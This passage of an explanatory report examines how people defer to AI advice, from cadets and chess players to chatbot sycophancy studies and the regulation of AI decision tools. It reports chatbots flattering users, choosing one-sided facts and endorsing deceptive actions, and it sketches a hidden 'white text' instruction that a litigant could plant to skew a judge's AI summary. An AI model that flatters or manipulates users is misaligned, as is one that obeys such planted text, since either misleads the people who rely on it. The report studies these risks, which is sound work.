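| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that this happened in 8.3% of trials for cadets and 18.2% for the public. About half of all the advice was wrong, so the rates are roughly twice as high if one counts only the trials with wrong advice.

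Kahn and colleagues describe the second row as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The figures probably exaggerate this aversion. The 1,592 public trials are about the number expected if the table includes every easier picture with AI advice (702 people × 5 pictures × 45%). The 45.1% would then include people who gave the right answer, learned that the AI agreed, and sensibly kept it. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

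The cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the AI's. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Neither the cadets nor the public responded significantly differently to the AI and the human analyst. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but in the experiment the sources described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets could not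 have known this, and an officer who receives an exaggerated claim about a real system's testing may not know how reliable the system is either.

In the full nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI tended to reject its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, which fits this pattern. But in the new study, knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Either West Point's training or the kind of student who chooses to go there could explain the cadets' results.

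The experiment is encouraging, but only about one narrow skill. It didn't test whether cadets would notice a target that the AI had failed to flag. The cadets also didn't have time to get used to a reliable machine. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of automation bias with aids that are consistently very accurate, so an officer who has seen Maven make 500 correct identifications might be less alert than these cadets. The cadets also only had to identify aircraft, not decide whether shooting one down would be worth the risk to people on the ground.

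### Whether faster analysis protects civilians

In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Supporters of military AI can cite such cases to argue that better analysis would save civilian lives. Software might also identify a building as a school or predict when fewer people will be nearby.

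The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that AI should support human decisions in war without replacing them. Wood and colleagues cite two of its advisers, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, who are concerned that decision support may increase harm to civilians. Even accurate software could do this if it leads an army to attack more often.

Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and hits civilians by mistake in 10% of them. Better software reduces the error rate to 4%. If the number of strikes stays the same, mistakes fall from 10 to 4. If the army uses the saved time to make 500 strikes, mistakes rise to 20. A defender of the software could reply that the army would have attacked all 500 targets eventually, and that the old method would have led to 50 mistakes. Whether the software reduced mistakes then depends on how many targets the army would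 have attacked without it, which nobody can observe.

If software cuts the analysis of a target from five hours to ten minutes, a commander could spend most of the time saved checking for civilians or asking for another opinion, or could use it to approve more targets. To encourage the extra checks, an army could limit how many strikes each commander may approve in a day, except in emergencies, and measure civilian deaths as carefully as it measures speed.

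US policy leaves commanders considerable discretion. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, and "appropriate" can mean different things for a missile-defence system with seconds to respond and a drone that searches a city for hours. The directive governs weapons, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it, even if commanders accept almost every recommendation.

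The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, applies more directly to such software. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a firmer commitment on nuclear weapons, affirming that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement does not prevent either country from using AI to analyse satellite or radar data for signs of an attack. If that analysis produced a false warning, a president with only minutes to respond could have full control of the decision and still launch because of the error.

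## Chatbots as advisers: one answer that informs, analyses and recommends

American intelligence analysts have to separate what their sources reported from what they themselves concluded, and they leave the policy decision to someone else. A chatbot asked for advice usually mixes facts, forecasts and a recommendation in a few fluent paragraphs. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots "collapse these intermediate steps into a single response", and that people who get used to this may lose the skill and motivation to define a problem and evaluate the evidence themselves.

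A loan officer can see that a credit score is only a number, even if her bank nearly always acts on it, but a chatbot's reply can look like a finished decision with reasons for it.

### A reply about closing a hospital ward

Suppose the manager of a small hospital asks a chatbot whether to close a 20-bed rehabilitation ward. The table divides an invented but plausible reply into its parts.

| Sentence in the reply | Part of the decision | What the manager also needs to know |
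|---|---|---|
| The ward was 60% full on average last year. | Information | It was 95% full in January. |
| Other wards have 14 empty beds on average, so they could take its patients. | Analysis | They had only 5 empty beds in January. |
| Closing it would save $2 million a year. | Analysis | The figure assumes that most of the nurses leave. |
| The disruption to patients would be modest. | Analysis and judgement | Families would make 4,000 longer journeys a year. |
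| You should therefore close the ward. | Judgement | The hospital could close it for the summer only. |

The first two sentences are true but misleading. On an average day, the ward's 12 patients would fit into the 14 empty beds elsewhere, but in January there would be 19 patients for 5 beds, leaving 14 without one.

The fourth sentence is the hardest to separate into forecast and judgement, because "modest" covers both how many people the closure would affect and how much that matters. The word "therefore" then suggests that the recommendation follows from the facts, but the recommendation also depends on how much it is worth spending to avoid a longer journey. If longer journeys were the only drawback, closing the ward would be right only if avoiding each one were worth less than $500 ($2 million divided by 4,000). A manager who sees that figure can disagree with it, but the reply doesn't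 include it.

The manager could ask for the facts with their sources, the forecasts with their assumptions, and a list of options with the priorities that would favour each. This would make the reply much easier to check, but the manager still wouldn't see the January figures if the chatbot had left them out.

A designer could also build the separation into the software. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat an AI's output as separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision, rather than as one recommendation to accept or reject. They designed eight kinds of these cues for doctors treating sepsis, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. In one prototype, the doctor selects a treatment plan and the program analyses it by estimating the risk that the patient will need a second-line drug.

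Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while using these displays on difficult cases. Different pieces had different effects, such as helping a physician resolve a contradiction in the case or leading her to consider an alternative. The study examined how physicians reasoned and what they found useful, so it is not evidence that patients would do better.

### Summaries and selected facts

A manager who distrusts a chatbot's recommendations can still be misled by its summaries of research. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how AI affects people, reports that language models tend to overgeneralise from the texts they summarise. For example, a study might find that early discharge after hip surgery was safe for patients under 70 at two hospitals. Without inventing anything, a chatbot might summarise this as "early discharge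 is safe after hip surgery", and a manager whose patients are mostly over 80 could wrongly conclude that the finding applies to them.

The survey also describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. They suggest that the summaries omitted details the readers needed. Less skilled readers may gain more than they lose, since the survey cites evidence that simplifying a text with ChatGPT improved students' comprehension. For a busy manager who wouldn't read the original, the choice is between reading a summary and reading nothing.

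A chatbot may also select facts that suit the user. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats it as a bias in the selection of data people see, unlike hallucination, which introduces falsehoods. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help.

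If the rule in such a task is "any rising numbers" and a person guesses "rising even numbers", the sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both, and she could see a hundred like it and grow surer of her guess each time. The sequence 3, 7, 20 fits only the rule and would show her that she was wrong, but a chatbot that favours pleasing answers may not offer it.

In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one the researchers told to supply confirming examples. Both made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident in their guesses. With the ordinary chatbot, confidence rose by only 5.4 points on average, and the change varied a lot between people.

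In the ward decision, the chatbot could give the manager facts that are all true but all favour one side. Suppose she starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and learns three facts that each seem twice as likely if closing is the right choice. Her odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if the chatbot would have found three facts in favour of closing whatever the truth was, they give her no reason to move from 50%. Checking each fact will not reveal the problem, because each one is true. She could ask separately for the best evidence against closing, but she would then have to judge which set of facts was more typical.

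### Managers who start from a false premise

Sycophancy affects recommendations as well. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 30 business scenarios, from day-to-day operations to long-term strategy. When a manager's instructions rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it and others tended to go along. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

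The same study tested what happens when a person clears up ambiguities before the model answers. A manager might ask for a repeat of "the successful strategy we applied during the economic crisis" and mean either 2008 or 2020. The models' advice improved after such clarifications, especially in how well it fit the scenario's constraints. This suggests that ambiguous questions cause some bad advice. However, an automated system graded the answers on qualities such as practicality and justification. People had validated its grading, but nobody could observe how the decisions would have turned out.

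Agreement from a chatbot may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. *Dead Cognitions* (2026), an essay on AI chat systems, cites a study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. Users who received this approval were less willing to take responsibility for what they had done. A manager who closes the ward after a chatbot praises her plan may feel she had independent support, even though the chatbot might have praised the opposite plan too.

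### How often people follow a wrong answer

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where a person hands over the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning.

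*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The table shows the results of the first experiment, which had 359 participants.

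| Outcome | No chatbot | Chatbot gave the right answer | Chatbot gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Consulted the chatbot | n/a | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they consulted it | n/a | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, probably often by giving the same tempting answer, so some of those who agreed with the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the whole fall came from people who consulted the chatbot, about 27 of every 100 consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one.

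Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Average accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

These people were still slightly better off with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. On the same figures, the chatbot would have helped them whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold is so low because they found the puzzles hard. An expert who would have solved 90% of the puzzles alone would lose far more by following bad answers.

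In the third experiment, 450 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. It also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so it was more discerning and not just more suspicious. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

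Shaw and Nave classify anyone who followed a wrong answer from the chatbot as having surrendered. Across all three experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But a participant might have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake herself, and her answer alone doesn't show whether she did. Each puzzle also had one correct answer, so people were handing over analysis rather than judgement. Shaw and Nave call for similar tests with everyday decisions and moral judgement. They also accept that deferring can be rational when the AI is more accurate.

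### Learning how far to trust a chatbot

People who use the same chatbot every day might learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI adviser argued for the correct answer every time in one group and for the wrong answer every time in another. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants now trusted it.

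When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that, without feedback, an AI with a good record and one with a bad record were equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes, instead of growing as the AI proved reliable.

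The questions were deliberately difficult. An earlier group answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little reason to prefer their own answers. Many people are in the same position when they ask a chatbot about law or medicine. A hospital manager would know more about her own wards, but her feedback would be slow and incomplete. If she closes the ward, she can't find out how the winter would have gone had it stayed open.

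The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants, not experts. People followed the AI 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely correlated with success, though this doesn't show that it caused the success. Advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when the participant was already confident in her answer. So finding a chatbot's argument convincing is weak evidence that it is right.

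Other research from 2026 suggests that AI can persuade people at least as well as skilled humans. Jones and colleagues report that AI has been better than human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements, and as good as expert consultants at influencing political opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In most such experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds, which people asking for advice don't do. But the same ability could make a one-sided reply about the ward very hard to resist.

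A chatbot's tone can also affect how sure people feel. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed higher after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. For the ward, "I don't know" would be useful because it would lead the manager to look up the January figures before deciding.

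### A recommended chess move or a warning to think

The cockpit experiments suggested that recommendations are riskier than descriptions when the machine is wrong. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues found that recommendations have a drawback even when the machine is right. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, a program showed the player the best move at critical moments. In others, it alerted the player to the critical moment without suggesting a move. In the rest, players had no help.

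Players who received the best move did better on that move. On later moves without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Warnings improved the immediate move by less, but players who received them also did better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves from the warnings alone, but weaker players got less from them and often needed to be told what to do.

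Poulidis and colleagues think that players put in less effort when the program gave them the move and so were less prepared for what came next. Another possible reason is that the recommended move left them in positions that were too difficult for them, however hard they had been thinking. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program chooses its move on the assumption that the best moves will follow, and a human player may not find them.

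For example, a brilliant move might be worth 3 if the player finds the right continuation and −2 if she does not, while a simple move is worth 1 either way. If p is the probability that she finds the continuation, the brilliant move is worth 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, on average. This exceeds 1 only when p is above 60%, so a grandmaster should play the brilliant move and a beginner should play the simple one. Advice that is correct in theory can therefore be bad for the person who receives it if it ignores her ability to carry it out.

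The same could be true of the ward. Closing it might be the best plan if the hospital can recruit enough nurses for home visits before winter, but a bad one if the hospital usually misses such deadlines. The manager probably knows more about this than the chatbot. She could also write her own plan first and ask the chatbot which of the plan's assumptions most need checking, which would be closer to the warnings in the chess study. This may not work as well as it did in chess, because the chess program identified critical moments very reliably and a chatbot may not.

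### When people and AI do worse together

Managers often like to keep a person involved because they expect a person and an AI together to do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that expectation in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

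Vaccaro and colleagues report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, where the AI had the same accuracy on both.

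| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation fits this. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one would be right about 95% of the time for the birds and 88% for the reviews. People who always knew which answer to trust would reach those figures. The participants came close with the birds (90%) but fell far short with the reviews (69%), where they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

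The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, they and the AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination performed better by an average of 0.19. This gain could be due to chance (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. A chatbot may therefore be more useful to the manager for drafting alternatives to closure than for advising her on whether to close the ward.

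Most of these experiments preceded the widespread use of chatbots, so the technology they tested is now outdated. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and if this pattern holds, adding a person would then lower accuracy more often. The GPT-4 diagnosis trial, where the model alone did better than physicians using it, looks like an example. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance that researchers measured, and an accuracy score does not show who can be held accountable for a decision.

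A later review of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), finds that researchers still pay limited attention to whether a person and a program together beat either one alone. It recommends measuring the person, the program and the pair wherever possible, because otherwise a study can show that AI helped people but not that the people added anything. It also notes that there is sometimes no AI result to compare, such as when the aim is for a person to learn.

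In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes both a substantial loss and a large gain. So there is very little direct evidence on whether it helps to have a machine do the analysis and people make the judgement.

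### Whether a machine can judge

All of this assumes that a person should make the final judgement. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, gave a moral reason for this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the right decision about a defendant or a psychiatric patient. But he thought people should still not give it such tasks, because it would lack the experience of living a human life and would therefore decide on grounds that no person should accept.

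The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgement, which he thought requires a commitment to the world and responsibility for one's actions. Someone with judgement cares whether her picture of a situation is true, and will abandon it if it isn't. Smith thought existing AI systems could not do this because nothing matters to them. The chatbot is unaffected if patients have no beds in January, but the manager will probably worry and may lose her job.

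The obvious reply to Smith is that performance is what counts. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing what a machine can do instead of asking whether it thinks. If hospitals that followed a chatbot's advice had fewer deaths and shorter waits than hospitals that relied on their managers, patients would have good reason to prefer the chatbot, even if nothing mattered to it. Having something to lose doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Bail judges facing re-election had a great deal at stake, and it made them detain more people with little effect on misconduct. Smith could answer that those judges cared about the wrong thing, but good judgement would then require more than a personal stake.

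Smith's argument also implies that a system that does not care whether its picture of the world is true should often fail to notice when a question rests on a false premise. The managerial scenarios tested roughly this, and some models challenged the flawed assumptions while others did not, which suggests that the failure depends on the model. Shaw and Nave expect AI to remain brittle in open-ended tasks and short of human understanding in the near term, but they did not test this, because each of their puzzles had one right answer.

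The reply based on performance also has a limit, because someone has to decide what counts as performing well. Researchers could compare forecasts of empty beds with what happened, but they could not score a recommendation to close the ward until someone had decided how much a family's longer journey counts against $2 million. A chatbot can propose a figure, which may be sensible, but the people affected by the closure can reasonably ask who adopted it on their behalf. Weizenbaum's objection is strongest here, because a better record of predictions would not answer it.

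OpenAI describes a similar division in its own work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". One company's choice to work this way is not evidence that a machine could not set priorities well. The people who set them may also rely on the system's account of which experiments succeeded. If they do, what the system includes in that account will influence what they decide to study next.

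## Rules that sort AI tasks by stage

OpenAI chose for itself which research tasks to hand to its software and which to leave to people. Regulators, courts and researchers have begun to write rules for choices like this. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | What the classification depends on | Who classifies the task |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The kind of task the software is meant to perform | The company that supplies the software |
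| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | The kind of task, and how easily a judge can check the result | The judge |
| Influence and consequence | How much weight the output carries and how bad a mistake would be | The organisation that wants to use the AI |
| Scores for each phase | The phase of the decision in which people use AI | The researchers who set the scores |

### Four ways out of the EU's high-risk duties

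The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that count as high-risk. An annex to the Act lists eight areas where this can happen, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts, and specifies which uses count in each area. Evaluating job applicants is one of them. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
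2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A system that profiles people can't use any of these exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work.

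Suppose a company receives 400 applications for an accountant's job. The table applies the four grounds to software the company might use. It is based on examples and explanations in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Ground | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Copying degrees and past jobs from CVs into a searchable database | Labelling CVs "useful" or "less useful" |
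| Improving finished work | Pointing out contradictions in a recruiter's completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting past patterns | Checking anonymised past decisions for inconsistencies | Evaluating the personal characteristics of individual recruiters |
| Preparatory task | Sorting degrees into standard categories | Scoring how well each applicant fits the job |

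Evaluating the recruiters is not exempt because it is profiling, even if the software never assesses an applicant.

The EU therefore draws the line roughly between information and analysis. Software that scores applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice. The Commission writes that a supplier cannot escape the duties simply by requiring a person to be involved, so they still apply when a clerk signs whatever the computer produces. AI that scores people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, and it can't be exempt because it profiles them. Under the GDPR, by contrast, SCHUFA's duties depended on how heavily lenders relied on its scores.

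Software can also make judgements before anyone has applied. The Commission would exempt software that turns a recruiter's chosen tasks and qualifications into a job description. The exemption would not apply if the software chose the qualifications itself, because they affect who can get the job.

A supplier can't avoid the duties by splitting a scoring system into modules that each look harmless. The Commission gives the example of a system for courts with many similar cases. One module extracts the facts of each claim, another finds similar past decisions, and a third suggests text for the judgment. The first module could be exempt on its own, but the combined system is high-risk.

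### When an exempt tool makes a mistake

The weakness of Article 6(3) is that a tool can affect a decision without evaluating anyone. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants have foreign degrees, and the database software fails to record 10 of those degrees. When the recruiter searches for people with an accounting degree, 10 qualified applicants won't appear. The software hasn't scored or ranked them, but the effect is the same as rejecting them.

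This would probably not change the software's classification, which depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission accepts that mistakes in transcripts of court hearings may affect people's fundamental rights, but it does not consider the software that produces them high-risk if it only transcribes. There is also no separate assessment of the remaining risk once a system meets one of the four conditions. Other laws, such as the GDPR, may still apply.

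The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies for an exemption, and it has an incentive to conclude that it does. Under the draft, the supplier must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the duties. The Commission also wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission counts a system as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the chatbot to choose staff. A company that gives an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the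 supplier's duties.

All of this is provisional because it comes from a draft, which the Commission published on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the February 2 deadline. The final version will not be binding either, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

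An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also postponed the duties. It moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the late guidelines helped speed up the amendment, and that more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. Until the duties apply, authorities can't find out how many suppliers will misuse the exemptions.

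### What judges may ask a chatbot to do

Judges in England and Wales have a much shorter list. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated October 8, replaced a version from April of that year. It describes these tasks as potentially useful:

- summarising large bodies of text
- suggesting topics for a presentation
- administrative work, such as writing and prioritising emails, transcribing meetings and composing memoranda

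It advises against using AI for legal research that turns up new information the judge can't verify independently. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

The guidance seems to sort tasks more by whether the judge can check the result than by whether they involve information, analysis or judgement. It discourages using AI to find relevant cases, even though this is a way of gathering information, and it approves summarising, which requires deciding which points matter. A chatbot may usefully remind a judge of a case she would recognise, but if it names one she has never heard of, the case may not exist.

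The objection to using chatbots for legal analysis is about performance, so it will weaken if they get better at legal reasoning. But the guidance also holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name and requires them always to read the underlying documents, and better performance would not remove that rule.

That rule limits how much time a summary can save. At two minutes a page, a 500-page bundle takes almost 17 hours to read and a 10-page summary takes 20 minutes. A judge who reads both spends 20 minutes more than she would without AI, although the summary may help her find her way around the bundle. If she reads only the summary, she breaks the rule and may miss a qualification that the chatbot left out.

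Someone may also have tampered with the summary. The guidance warns about "white text", which a person can't see on the page but a computer can read. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction to play down the other side's evidence. A judge who reads the documents will notice that the summary doesn't match them, even if she never finds the hidden instruction.

EU courts will have to distinguish between kinds of AI summary. The EU's AI Act lists AI as high-risk if it helps a judge interpret the facts or the law, or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes purely administrative work such as anonymising judgments. The European Commission's draft would exempt a public case-law database that summarises published decisions, but software that summarised the key arguments from a hearing for the judge might be high-risk. A court could still use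 that software if both the court and the supplier met the extra duties.

The same distinction applies to legal research. Software that reads the facts of a dispute and suggests which precedents apply is high-risk, while a keyword search for cases about child maintenance is not. The Commission would exempt software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions she has not addressed, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. Like the warnings in the chess experiment, such a list shows the judge where to think again but leaves the conclusion to her.

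Dane County, Wisconsin, takes nearly the opposite approach to the English judges, since its court officially supplies the analysis and a recommendation at bail hearings. But a fixed formula gives the same answer every time and researchers can test it on past defendants, while a judge who puts her own question to a public chatbot has no such record to rely on. The two approaches therefore conflict less than they seem to. Still, the Dane County trial suggested that official approval doesn't guarantee that a formula predicts well.

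The English guidance leaves judges to apply it to their own work and to discuss with their staff how they use AI. Judges don't generally have to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment, so if a judge ignored the advice and relied on a chatbot's analysis, the people in the case might never find out.

### Influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a different approach in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI that companies use to support regulatory decisions about drugs. The "model risk" depends on how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with the other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is reliable enough for the job.

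This approach can exempt a tool that supplies a single fact even when it is riskier than a tool that makes a recommendation. Suppose a hospital uses one tool to check surgeons' licences against an official register and another to rank applicants for a job in its café. The Commission's draft would treat the ranking tool as high-risk but exempt the licence checker if it reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and passes any problems to a person. The figures in the table are invented.

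| Tool | Chance that a wrong output determines the result | Harm if it does | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence checker | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Café job ranking | 20% | 10 | 2 |

If the licence checker wrongly reports "not confirmed", someone will look into it, but a wrong "confirmed" will probably go unchecked, and an unqualified surgeon may start operating. The café manager interviews every applicant anyway, so a bad ranking has less effect.

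The last column leaves out how often each tool is wrong. This makes sense if the column is used to decide how much testing a tool needs, since the error rate may be unknown before testing. Once the hospital knows the error rates, it should include them. A licence checker that is wrong once in 10,000 uses causes the same expected harm per use as a ranking tool that is wrong 4.5% of the time.

The EU still has good reason to worry about the ranking tool. If hundreds of employers buy the same product and it marks down applicants with disabilities, it could shut those applicants out of a large part of the job market. A calculation for one café would leave this out. An organisation using the influence-and-consequence approach therefore has to judge whose losses to count and over how many decisions.

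A tool's influence is also hard to predict before people start using it. A manager might plan to interview everyone but, after a busy month, interview only the top five. An insurer that penalises reviewers for departing from an estimate could give it a great deal of influence, even if it had little before. The organisation would have to measure influence again once the tool has been in use for a while, for example by checking how often people reject its wrong outputs.

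### Matching oversight to risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, apply similar reasoning outside drug regulation, considering the influence of AI outputs and the consequences of incorrect decisions. They use the level of risk to choose among three forms of oversight. With a human in command, people keep ultimate authority over the system. For medium and high risks, they recommend keeping a human in the loop. For low risks, they consider it suitable to have a human on the loop, where the system works independently while someone monitors it and steps in when necessary.

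One of their low-risk examples is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It handles most reports alone, and a person reviews those it can't resolve, including any that raise concerns about seriousness. But if the software mistakes a serious side effect for a non-serious one, it may not pass the report on. That makes deciding which reports are non-serious the riskiest part of the work, so a person should check at least a sample of the reports the software handled alone.

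Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that adding a person to the process does not settle who is accountable and may create a scapegoat. They also cite an argument that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them, so institutions should replace them as the main safeguard.

Businesses use a related scheme. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a business research centre, sorts decisions by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the answer is from the data. Ambiguity is a rough measure of how much judgement a decision needs. The briefing recommends automating decisions that are low in both and having people lead those that are high in both. When the answer is clear but the risk is high, it recommends that people set limits in advance and handle exceptions.

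The briefing's main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. Its leaders set a rule that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used this rule to decide which conversations AI could handle alone. One wrong price might cost a customer $2, but the same mistake repeated for a million customers would cost them $2 million in total.

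The scheme is less useful for separating information from recommendations, because it divides a decision into framing, acting and learning, and "acting" covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the choice. It is based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, which show how managers divide the work but not whether the division led to better decisions.

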